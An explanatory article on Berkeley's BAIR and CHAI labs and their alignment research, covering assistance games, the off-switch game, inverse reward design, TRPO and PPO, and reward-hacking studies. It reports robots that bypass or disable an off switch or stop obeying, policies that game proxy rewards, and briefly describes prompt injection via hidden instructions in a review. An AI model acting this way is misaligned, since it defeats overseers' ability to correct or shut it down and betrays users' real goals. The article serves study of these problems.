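# Berkeley AI Research (BAIR) and its role in alignment research

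## What is BAIR, and how does CHAI fit inside it?

Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) is the umbrella laboratory for artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley. It includes research groups in computer vision, machine learning, natural language processing, planning and robotics, each led by its own professor. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is part of BAIR. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and several colleagues founded it in 2016 to work on AI safety. Researchers at both have contributed to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want it to pursue. Some professors and students belong to both, so attributing a result to one or the other takes some care.

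### Founders, directors and size

Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision, founded BAIR and co-leads it, according to Embedded Vision Summit's *Trevor Darrell*, a 2025 conference biography. CITRIS's *Pieter Abbeel*, a profile from a University of California research institute, lists Abbeel, a roboticist, as co-director. Anca Dragan, also a roboticist, writes in her biography, L4DC's *Anca Dragan*, that she helped found the lab and serves on its steering committee. A later biography on Underline, a site for conference talks, describes her committee role as a past one.

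None of these biographies gives a founding date for BAIR. The earliest year linked to the name is 2016, when Dragan started a "Berkeley/BAIR" summer camp for high-school students, according to *AI Will Change the World. Who Will Change AI?*, a guest post for BAIR by a graduate of the camp. The graduate may have been using a name the lab adopted later. BAIR existed by July 2017, when it started a blog, and it probably began in or before 2016, the year CHAI was founded.

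An undated profile, Robohub's *BAIR Blog*, puts BAIR at over two dozen faculty and more than a hundred graduate students. In November 2020 BAIR reported over 30 faculty and 200 graduate students and postdocs. The faculty is probably well above that figure now, since BAIR (2026) lists 37 doctoral graduates that year, advised by 31 different professors. Their subjects range from protein design to traffic control. Only one of the 37, Niklas Lauffer, names AI safety as a research field, though a few others work on related problems, such as auditing generative models or safety guarantees for autonomous aircraft.

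BAIR is based on the top floor of Berkeley Way West, on the Berkeley campus. *UC Berkeley BAIR*, a page by Blitz, the architects of that space, quotes an assistant dean of engineering on the lab's move there from "four disparate buildings". The plan in 2020 was to house more than a dozen professors and 120 students on the floor. A good part of the membership would remain elsewhere, with visiting desks for people from the other BAIR groups.

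BAIR's research groups are only loosely connected. In *My Third Berkeley AI Research Blog Post*, danieltakeshi (2020), a doctoral student who looked after the lab's blog at the time, describes posting a paper from Ken Goldberg's group on teaching a robot to smooth fabric. A few days later, Lerrel Pinto presented essentially the same results from a parallel project in Abbeel's group. Neither group had known what the other was doing, though the student was pleased that more people were working on the topic. So BAIR doesn't have a research programme in the sense that a company does, and its contributions to alignment usually come from a particular professor and a handful of students.

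### A household robot and five terms

Much of the Berkeley work on alignment started with robots, as did its vocabulary. A post on BAIR's blog describes an imaginary robot waiter serving people at a dining table. Its designer has to write a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes and so sets the robot's goal. The obvious one gives a point for each dish served. To make the robot hurry, the designer also discounts the point for every step the robot takes before the dish arrives. If each step cuts the value by 10%, a dish that arrives after five steps earns 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and one that arrives after ten earns 0.35.

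The robot then needs a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. For example, the policy might tell it to go left when it is at the kitchen door with a full tray. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The robot tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make the actions that led to more reward more likely.

Suppose a vase stands on the short route to the table. With these numbers, the five extra steps of the detour lower the robot's reward by 0.24 points per dish. Breaking the vase doesn't lower it, because the reward function contains no term for vases, so a well-trained robot will take the short route and break the vase. According to the post, a system trained this way optimises only the features in its reward function and is indifferent to everything else, and people leave out a great deal because they rarely have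 to ask for things to stay as they are. This is a failure of alignment rather than learning, because the household also wanted to keep its vase.

The designer could add a penalty for vases, then one for rugs and one for the cat. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people instead watch pairs of short recordings of the robot at work and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, so it can score behaviour that nobody has judged. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy on those scores instead of the hand-written points. Companies use the same procedure on chatbots, with written answers in place of recordings. The learned score may still leave out the vase, as the designer's points did, if the vase was out of shot in every recording.

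### Six professors and the CHAI list

Six Berkeley professors appear repeatedly in the history of this work. Stuart Russell's research covers machine learning, probabilistic reasoning and the philosophical foundations of AI. According to CHAI's *Our People*, more than 1,300 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig, and his current concerns include autonomous weapons and the long-term relation of AI to humanity. Anca Dragan works on human–robot interaction, designing algorithms for robots that take account of the people around them as well as their own task. Pieter Abbeel developed apprenticeship learning, where a machine learns from an expert's demonstrations, and used it to fly helicopter aerobatics that only exceptional human pilots can manage. He later turned to deep reinforcement learning, which represents the policy with a large neural network. Sergey Levine works on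 robot learning, and his two students in the 2026 class studied how robots can learn from large amounts of earlier data and then improve by reinforcement learning. Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician, studies how reliable machine-learning systems are, particularly in conditions unlike those of their training. Dawn Song comes from computer security and works on attacks against machine-learning models and on defences.

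CHAI is part of BAIR as an organisation, but some of its members are from outside BAIR. Its faculty list includes Russell, Abbeel and Dragan, but not Levine, Steinhardt or Song. It also includes people who were never part of a Berkeley AI lab, such as Bart Selman of Cornell and Michael Wellman and Satinder Singh Baveja of Michigan. Tom Griffiths, a cognitive scientist now at Princeton who used to run a laboratory at Berkeley, is listed too. Parts of the page are out of date. For example, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo is still listed as a Berkeley professor who will move to Princeton in July 2018.

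The list is a poor guide to who works with whom. Levine is not on it, but he co-authored a 2023 paper with Russell on defeating Go-playing programs, which appears among CHAI's publications for that year.

### What "embedded" amounts to

CHAI's director, Russell (2023), describes the centre in *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* as "embedded within the Berkeley AI Research Lab" and as a hub for technical AI safety. Its aim, which BAIR as a whole does not share, is to turn AI research "towards provably beneficial systems". By this he means that someone must be able to prove that a system will work across a wide range of expected and unexpected situations, not just observe that it seems to work. That is a demanding standard, and Russell grants in the same report that nobody knows the principles on which large language models, the systems behind chatbots, operate.

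CHAI's student researchers published 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023. Their subjects included how machines can learn from imperfect human instructions, the harm that recommender systems do (the programs that choose what people see on social media and in online shops), and ways of breaking deep-learning systems. Over the same year the centre added three postdocs, four affiliated professors and two graduate students, so it is small compared with BAIR.

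BAIR and CHAI share some of their people. Mark Nitzberg is the executive director of CHAI and also the head of strategic outreach for BAIR. Russell and Sanjit Seshia advised Lauffer, the one safety specialist in BAIR's class of 2026, and CHAI's list for 2023 includes a paper that Lauffer wrote with Russell. Hanlin Zhu, whom Russell advised jointly with Jiantao Jiao, is also on both lists, but describes his field as the reasoning of language models. Both labs can fairly claim such work, so comparing the number of "BAIR papers on safety" with the number of "CHAI papers" would count some papers twice.

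### Donors and companies

The two bodies differ most in who pays for them. CHAI is supported by gifts from independent donors who, in Russell's description, "share an interest in achieving its objective". It did not hold its first government-funded workshop until October 2022, when the US National Science Foundation paid for a weekend in Berkeley on provably safe AI with 51 attendees. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit separate from the university, also supports CHAI by employing Russell's executive assistant, who works at the centre on his research and advocacy.

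BAIR's best-documented outside income comes from companies in a membership scheme called the BAIR Open Research Commons. Facebook AI (2019) announced its support in June 2019 and named Amazon, Google, Samsung and the chip company Wave Computing as other participants. As of BAIR's November 2020 announcement, the participants were Alibaba, Amazon, Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Samsung. The programme opened with funding for more than twenty joint projects. Members pay a fee, but BAIR did not state the amount in its announcement.

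The terms tend to favour the university. All work, data and results produced on campus are non-exclusive, so no member can keep them to itself. BAIR "expects" rather than "requires" open publication and the release of code, but the announced terms give no company a veto. Berkeley students lead the design of the projects, and their home departments must approve the research beforehand. In joint projects, the company and the university hold the intellectual property equally. Companies can also place researchers on the premises, in shared rooms called "lablets".

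A company's fee, then, mostly buys closeness to the researchers. When Clarifai, which sells AI software, joined in November 2024, its director of research spoke of access to "some of the brightest minds in AI". The scheme was evidently still recruiting seven years after the blog started, and Darrell co-leads it, according to his 2025 biography.

This arrangement is awkward on paper, because CHAI's researchers hold that recommender systems already do preventable harm, and several of the Commons members run the largest recommender systems in the world. Separate donors give CHAI some protection from that conflict, and the publication terms give some to everyone else in the building. The separation is incomplete because individual professors have ties to both sides. For example, Microsoft Research's page about the partnership includes a warm endorsement from Dragan, one of CHAI's principal investigators.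 Nothing here indicates that a company has distorted a result, but an influence on which research questions students can easily get funded would be much harder to detect.

### The BAIR Blog

The lab has also published the BAIR Blog since July 2017. In the launch post, BAIR called sharing its results a core part of its mission. It planned to keep conference papers and talks as the main channel and to use the blog to present recent findings to a general audience, with a new post every week. The first research post was also about a household robot, which has to answer questions about the objects around it.

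Students, postdocs and faculty write the posts. In the early years a student had to email colleagues to ask for them, according to danieltakeshi, who maintained the blog. By danieltakeshi's figures, it had 5,878 email subscribers in spring 2020. Of these, 41 percent opened a typical notice, and 6.8 percent of those who opened it clicked through to the post, or about 160 readers per mailing. Most visitors must have arrived by other routes, since even the maintainer's own middling posts had drawn about 10,000 page views each. Chelsea Finn's post on a method that lets neural networks adapt quickly to new tasks was by far the most popular, and most of the other favourites were about reinforcement learning.

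Safety has been a modest part of BAIR's work. The launch post does not list it among the lab's research areas, though the Robohub profile includes "human-compatible AI" as a theme that cuts across them. Two of the ten entries on the front page of BAIR's blog on 5 June 2026 were related to safety. One described defences against prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a language model will read, such as a restaurant review that tells the model to recommend the restaurant. The defences cut the success rate of more than a dozen simple attacks to around zero, and that of stronger attacks, which use a computer search to find the most effective wording, to below 15 percent. The other entry was on interpretability, the study of why a model gives the output it does, and presented this as a step towards safer AI. The remaining eight were the graduate showcase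 and posts on subjects such as microscope and camera design, protein generation, video prediction and faster reasoning in language models. Because the blog depends on volunteers, this count is weak evidence of the lab's priorities, but it is consistent with the graduate list, where safety is also one subject among many.

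## How did Berkeley researchers propose that machines learn what people want?

The robot waiter's designer probably can't list everything that matters, so Berkeley researchers have mostly tried to have the machine infer the reward function from people. Depending on the proposal, the evidence is a person's behaviour, an order, a press of the off switch or even the reward function the designer wrote.

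### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts with somebody's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Russell (1998) proposed the idea in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Two years later he and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which describes all the reward functions that would make a given policy optimal and gives three algorithms for choosing among them.

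Many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour. More plausible reward functions can also be hard to tell apart. If a woman always carries the plates around the vase, she may care about the vase or dislike the draught on the shorter route, and these explanations have different implications once someone moves the vase. As a rule of thumb, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions that make the observed behaviour better than the alternatives by a wide margin. This excludes the zero function but doesn't guarantee that the selected function is the person's own.

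Assuming that the person is perfectly rational doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves this for a case with two possible goals, where every action that is best for the first goal is also best for the second. For example, someone who wants tea fills the kettle, while someone who wants any hot drink might fill the kettle or turn on the coffee machine. If a robot starts with even odds and sees her fill the kettle, it can only raise the odds to two to one in favour of tea.

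### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified two flaws in IRL as a route to alignment. The first, which is easy to fix, is that a robot that copies a person's reward function will learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. The second is that IRL assumes the person does the task as efficiently as possible, as if unobserved. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it. A teacher would also show where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil would ask what the buttons do.

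Berkeley researchers proposed the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, on both of their actions, and on θ, a set of numbers that describes what the human values. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability for each possible θ. At each step, both see the state, choose an action, observe the other's choice and receive the reward. Because they share this reward, the robot has a reason to learn what the human values and the human has a reason to teach it, even without a separate reward for learning or teaching.

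An example from the paper shows why teaching differs from performing. A human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. A robot that expects her to act this way concludes that she likes staples much more than paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She does better overall by making one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

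Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also compared the two styles of demonstration in a navigation task with 500 randomly chosen reward functions. The robot learned better from demonstrations designed to teach than from expert ones on all three measures. However, the demonstrator was a program. The theory of optimal play also assumes that human and robot can agree on a joint plan beforehand, which the researchers acknowledge is infeasible with real people.

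They end by hoping to design machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". This closely matches Russell's programme for provably beneficial AI, which he and Norvig included in the fourth edition of their textbook, published in 2020. Earlier editions assumed that a designer supplies the machine's objective. In the fourth, they drop that assumption and teach assistance games. The guarantees from such proofs depend on assumptions about the person and the machine, and critics have focused on those assumptions.

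### The off-switch game, with numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study whether a robot would let a human turn it off. The robot moves first and has three options. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the off switch. A robot with a fixed goal often has a reason to bypass the human, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

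Suppose a robot believes its action has a 60% chance of being worth +4 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −5. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4 on average. If the robot waits and she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is worth +4 and stops it when it is worth −5, so waiting yields 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. The robot therefore does better by leaving its off switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to respect off switches. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

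Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting yields 2.4 × (1 − e) − 2 × e, which is 2.4 − 4.4e. This is better than 0.4 as long as e is below about 45%, so a robot this uncertain should defer even to someone who does only a little better than a coin toss. The limit falls quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the action is worth +4 | Average from acting at once | Average from waiting for a faultless human | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
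|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.40 | 2.40 | 45% |
| 90% | 3.10 | 3.60 | 12% |
| 99% | 3.91 | 3.96 | 1.2% |

The paper uses a bell curve of beliefs and a human who errs mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is the same. It is sometimes sensible. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

### When the robot is certain, or wrong

The bottom row of the table leads to an objection that critics call the problem of fully updated deference. The robot waits because the human's decision gives it information. Once it has learned all it can about what she values, her decision adds nothing, and it has no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

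In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that becomes less obedient as it learns what a person wants. The person gives orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses them to estimate what she values, then does whatever looks best on that estimate. It performs better than a robot that follows every order because it learns to ignore her mistakes, and eventually it obeys only when her order is the best one.

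That is a good outcome if the robot's model of her is right. When the researchers left features she cared about out of the model, the robot obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient one. For instance, a robot with no concept of vases can't make sense of an order to take the long way round, so it may treat it as a mistake. Adding irrelevant features did less harm. The robot became more obedient than necessary, but it still learned to outperform a blindly obedient one.

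Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots models that are too complex rather than too simple. They also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders regardless and checks whether its model could account for each one. If the model often fails, the robot keeps obeying. This helped in the simulations, but the simulated human made exactly the kind of random errors that the robot's model assumed.

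A mistake in the reward function itself can be worse. In an example from *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), the robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human values. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error. A robot with this error values the −50 outcome at +54, so it takes the risky action whatever the human says. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which adds an average loss of 2.5, while the best possible outcome is worth only 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot still expects +54 if it carries on.

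Carey then considers a robot with a hard-coded rule to shut down on command. The human can now achieve an average of 0.9. This protection also fails if the robot can take a route where nobody can press the button.

One reply is that a robot's failure to defer does little harm when its confidence is justified. At 99% in the table, waiting for a faultless human adds only 0.05. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues advise designers to represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, since an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) supports this emphasis on uncertainty with a proof that, if the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

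But Carey's main point still holds despite these replies. People want an off switch mainly for cases where the other safeguards have failed, and in this game the switch depends on one of those safeguards, the robot's model of what people value. The off-switch game is a good argument for building uncertainty into machines, but a much weaker one for doing without a separate way to shut them down.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. The human knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely:

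| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs the old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to say yes on the new system and no on the old one, for an average of 1. If the assistant instead runs the old code without asking and asks only about the new code, the average rises to 1.75. So a perfectly rational human would sometimes want a fully cooperative assistant to act without asking her.

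If a person knows everything her AI assistant knows, the assistant can always defer to her without loss. But Garber and colleagues prove that giving her only some of the missing information can make the assistant defer less. This complicates supervision, because bypassing the off switch is not a reliable sign that the assistant's goals are wrong.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

Designers still write reward functions by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written function as evidence about what the designer wanted and consider the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

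In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps contain only dirt, grass and targets, so her reward function doesn't include lava. A robot that follows this function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route. A robot using inverse reward design considers which intended reward functions would have made Alice's version a good choice for the training maps. A function that penalises lava would have led to the same driving on those maps as one that ignores it, so the robot can't tell which she meant. It plans for the worst plausible case and goes round the lava.

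The method expresses this as a probability model. If w is the reward Alice intends and w̃ is the one she writes, the probability that she writes w̃ is proportional to exp(β × V). Here V is the average score, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in training, and β represents Alice's assumed skill at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible w given w̃.

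The researchers tested the method on maps with 5% lava. A robot with a lava sensor reliably avoided the lava, and a robot with only 50 raw measurements of each square mostly avoided it. The method did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, since the classifier could mistake lava for a target. The method also reduced reward hacking in a variant with two conflicting sensors. Its drawback is that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. The researchers suggest that the robot should ask the designer instead.

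Other Berkeley work drew on more kinds of evidence about what people want. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) note that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot that sees an intact vase in a busy room can therefore infer that people have been taking care not to break it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) brings these methods into one framework, which treats demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and even pressing the off switch as choices that a roughly rational person makes from a set of options.

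### Does the approach scale?

Most of these examples are tiny, and assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan while uncertain about the goal. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows the reward. Even so, assistance games in earlier research had fewer than 20 possible goals.

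The robot also needs a realistic model of the human. Carroll, Shah and colleagues showed this in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), using a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Agents trained with copies of themselves acted as if their partner would play as they did, so one might wait at its usual pot while the human filled the other. In a study with 60 people, an agent trained with a simple model that imitated human play scored higher than these agents in three of the five kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

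In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tackled both problems in Minecraft, a game in which players build with blocks. A person builds a house from a plan, and the assistant helps without seeing it. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. Since the assistant didn't know the plan, most of its early blocks were wrong, and it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero is based on AlphaZero, which mastered Go and chess by searching through possible future moves. AssistanceZero also predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It uses these predictions in its search and updates them as the person builds.

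The researchers first tested AssistanceZero with a simulated builder. Alone, the builder completed 71% of the house in 200 actions. With the assistant, the pair completed 80%, and the builder needed 158 actions. The assistant built 27% of the house, while one trained with PPO built 0%. The researchers then trained the assistant with a more realistic simulated builder, which combined planning with imitation of how five people played. That assistant cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179, while one trained to imitate a human helper cut them to 241.

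The results held up with real people, who rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human helper. The expert was Micah Carroll, the first author of the Overcooked study. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After they broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would break the others.

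This is good evidence that assistance games can work with very large numbers of goals. It doesn't show that they are better than RLHF, because Laidlaw and colleagues compared their assistant only with an equivalent of RLHF's first stage. Minecraft also makes scoring easy, because each block can be checked against the plan. For chatbots, the researchers suggest treating messages as moves, with one language model playing the user and another judging whether the task is complete. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions and less reason to deceive the user. But its training would depend on the judge's verdict, which is itself a proxy for what the user wants.

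Later work on language models has taken different approaches. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to help a language-model agent decide when to ask the user what they meant. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a way to train a coding assistant without inferring the user's goals. The assistant learns to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the important design decisions to the programmer.

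In the December talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan (2023) said that her group was already learning rewards from people's choices between two options in 2015 and 2016, an approach later known as RLHF. She also warned that the usual model of people, as rational apart from random errors, is "completely wrong", and that even a small error in a model of people can ruin the reward a machine learns from it. Her group had found conditions under which a better model of people guarantees a better reward, though she doubted that human behaviour quite meets them.

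By July 2025, Dragan was working on Google's Gemini models. That month she gave an invited talk, *What to optimize for*, at the machine-learning conference ICML, tracing her interest in choosing the right objective from robot arms through her Berkeley lab to Gemini. She said this experience was helping her team make Gemini useful and safe. Her claim is about the value of studying the problem, and it is not evidence that Gemini is trained with an assistance game.

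## What did Berkeley's work on reinforcement learning and robustness contribute?

Once people have written a reward function or a machine has inferred one, an algorithm has to find a policy that scores well on it. The algorithm used in early RLHF builds on work done at Berkeley in 2015. Other Berkeley researchers studied how trained policies fail, either because the reward didn't accurately represent what people wanted or because an opponent found a weakness.

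### From TRPO to chatbots

Reinforcement learning improves a policy in steps, each based on a batch of attempts recorded using the current policy. These recordings are a poor guide to how a very different policy would perform, so too large a step can ruin the policy, which then produces the next batch.

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, limited the size of each step. All five were at Berkeley. Their method, TRPO, looks for the new policy that solves this problem:

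maximise the average of ρ × A, subject to: average KL(old policy, new policy) ≤ δ

Here A is the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's usual behaviour in that situation. The ratio ρ is the new policy's probability of taking the action divided by the old policy's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and δ is the largest average divergence TRPO allows between the old and new policies. The algorithm makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely, as far as it can within that limit.

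The researchers first proved that a stricter method, which penalizes the largest KL divergence in any situation, never makes the policy worse if the advantages are exact. But the penalty is so heavy that the policy would barely change. If rewards lose 1% of their value per step, the penalty per unit of divergence is almost 40,000 times the largest advantage. TRPO's fixed limit allows steps large enough to be useful, but loses the guarantee. In practice, policies trained with TRPO still tended to improve steadily, and they learned to control simulated swimmers and walkers and to play Atari games from the screen image.

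TRPO needs an estimate of each action's advantage. Adding up all the rewards that follow an action gives the right answer on average, but it is noisy because later actions also affect the total. A learned prediction of future reward is less noisy but can be wrong. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), also at Berkeley, combined the two approaches in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. At each step, generalized advantage estimation (GAE) calculates a prediction error, δₜ = reward + γ × (next prediction) − (current prediction), where γ is the discount. It then adds up these errors, multiplying the one l steps ahead by (γλ)^l. When λ is 0, only the first error counts, and when λ is 1, they all count, discounted only by γ. GAE doesn't limit how far the policy moves, so the researchers used it with a trust region. A simulated two-legged robot learned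 to run, and to stand up from lying on the ground, with the equivalent of one to two weeks of experience.

TRPO is fairly complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, by then at OpenAI, replaced its constraint with a simpler objective:

maximise the average of min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy took a good action 10% of the time. Raising that to 12% improves the proximal policy optimization (PPO) objective, but raising it further adds nothing. If the action was bad, lowering its probability improves the objective only until it reaches 8%. Because PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, a change in the wrong direction is still penalized in full. Clipping removes the incentive for large changes, but the policy can still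 make them.

PPO with clipping averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where 0 is a random policy's score and 1 is the best result on each task. The best version with a KL penalty instead of clipping averaged 0.74, and a version with neither averaged −0.39, largely because of a very low score on one task.

According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), OpenAI used PPO to train InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The reward came from a model of people's preferences, minus a penalty for moving away from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning. PPO's clipping discourages large changes from the most recent policy, but many small changes can still add up to a large one, which the penalty discourages.

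Developers have since adopted other methods for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In 2024 most developers of open models preferred direct preference optimization, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. In 2025 the use of reinforcement learning grew again with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. In 2026 developers are also using reinforcement learning to train agents over many turns. DeepSeek's R1 model, which popularised verifiable rewards, was trained with GRPO, a variant of PPO that keeps the clipping but scores each answer relative to others to the same question. Researchers are still revising the clipping step. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) removes it, and *TROLL* (2025) returns to explicit trust regions.

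TRPO and PPO made RLHF practical, but they also advanced AI capabilities, so it would be misleading to count them as alignment research alone. The 2015 papers were about locomotion and games, and their methods will maximise a harmful reward as readily as a good one. Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards now makes models better at mathematics and programming. Lambert describes a 28-day run on 224 processors for the open model Olmo 3.1, whose performance was still rising when the developers had to stop.

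### Reward hacking in more capable agents

A stronger optimiser can also exploit a flawed reward more thoroughly. Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wanted, while doing badly on the real goal. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, at Caltech, and Bhatia and Steinhardt, at Berkeley, tested how reward hacking changes as agents become more capable. They wrote nine proxy rewards for four simulations and trained policies of different sizes on each. The largest policies had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

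| Simulation | Intended goal | Proxy reward | True reward as policies grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, gentle driving | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Same | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Same | Average speed in place of commute time | Sudden fall |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Sudden fall |
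| Covid-19 policy | Balance health, economic and political costs | Too small a penalty for illness | No fall |
| Covid-19 policy | Same | Political cost left out | Sudden fall |
| Atari game Riverraid | Score points with smooth movement | Too small a penalty for movement | No fall |
| Atari game Riverraid | Score points | Survive while shooting little | No fall |
| Insulin dosing | Low total cost to the patient | Medical risk in place of cost | Fall without a sudden shift |

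The clearest case is a motorway junction where the policy controls some of the cars and is rewarded for average speed. Small policies learned to merge by slightly slowing the other traffic. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road, which raised the average because the more numerous cars on the motorway could drive faster, but the people in the stopped cars never reached their destinations. Pan and colleagues call such a sudden change in behaviour a phase transition. These changes are a problem for anyone who monitors AI by extrapolating trends, because they are hard to predict from the results of smaller policies.

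Other results depend on the researchers' choice of true reward. In the Covid-19 simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions earlier and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counts as misaligned only because early restrictions are politically damaging. Many patients would prefer the outcome of the insulin policy, which reduced medical risk but spent more on insulin, at $0.32 a unit, than it saved on emergency visits, at $1,350 each.

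The proxy and true rewards were usually positively correlated even when reward hacking occurred, so a proxy can look sound and still fail. The researchers also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. Each of the three detectors they tested scored barely above chance or lower on at least one of five tasks.

### A definition and a proposed remedy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, all at Berkeley, turned this observation into a definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). The definition starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for human driving because people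 rarely stop on slip roads indefinitely. It fails once the optimised policy leaves the range of behaviour where the correlation held.

The remedy is to penalise leaving that range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the base policy,

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

The χ² divergence measures how much the new policy's mix of situations and actions differs from the base policy's. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 0.9. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.8, or 0.375. If χ² is 4, the formula allows a fall of up to 0.375. Training should therefore maximise the proxy minus a multiple of √χ², with a smaller multiple for a better proxy.

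The new penalty differs from the one in standard RLHF in two ways. Standard RLHF penalises changes in the policy's choice of actions, but a slightly lower insulin dose at every step can take a patient to dangerous glucose levels that the base policy never reaches. The new penalty also covers the situations the policy reaches. In addition, it rises much faster than the KL divergence used in RLHF for behaviour that was very unlikely under the base policy. Only this second difference applies to a chatbot giving single replies.

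The researchers tested the penalties in five environments. Higher true reward is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
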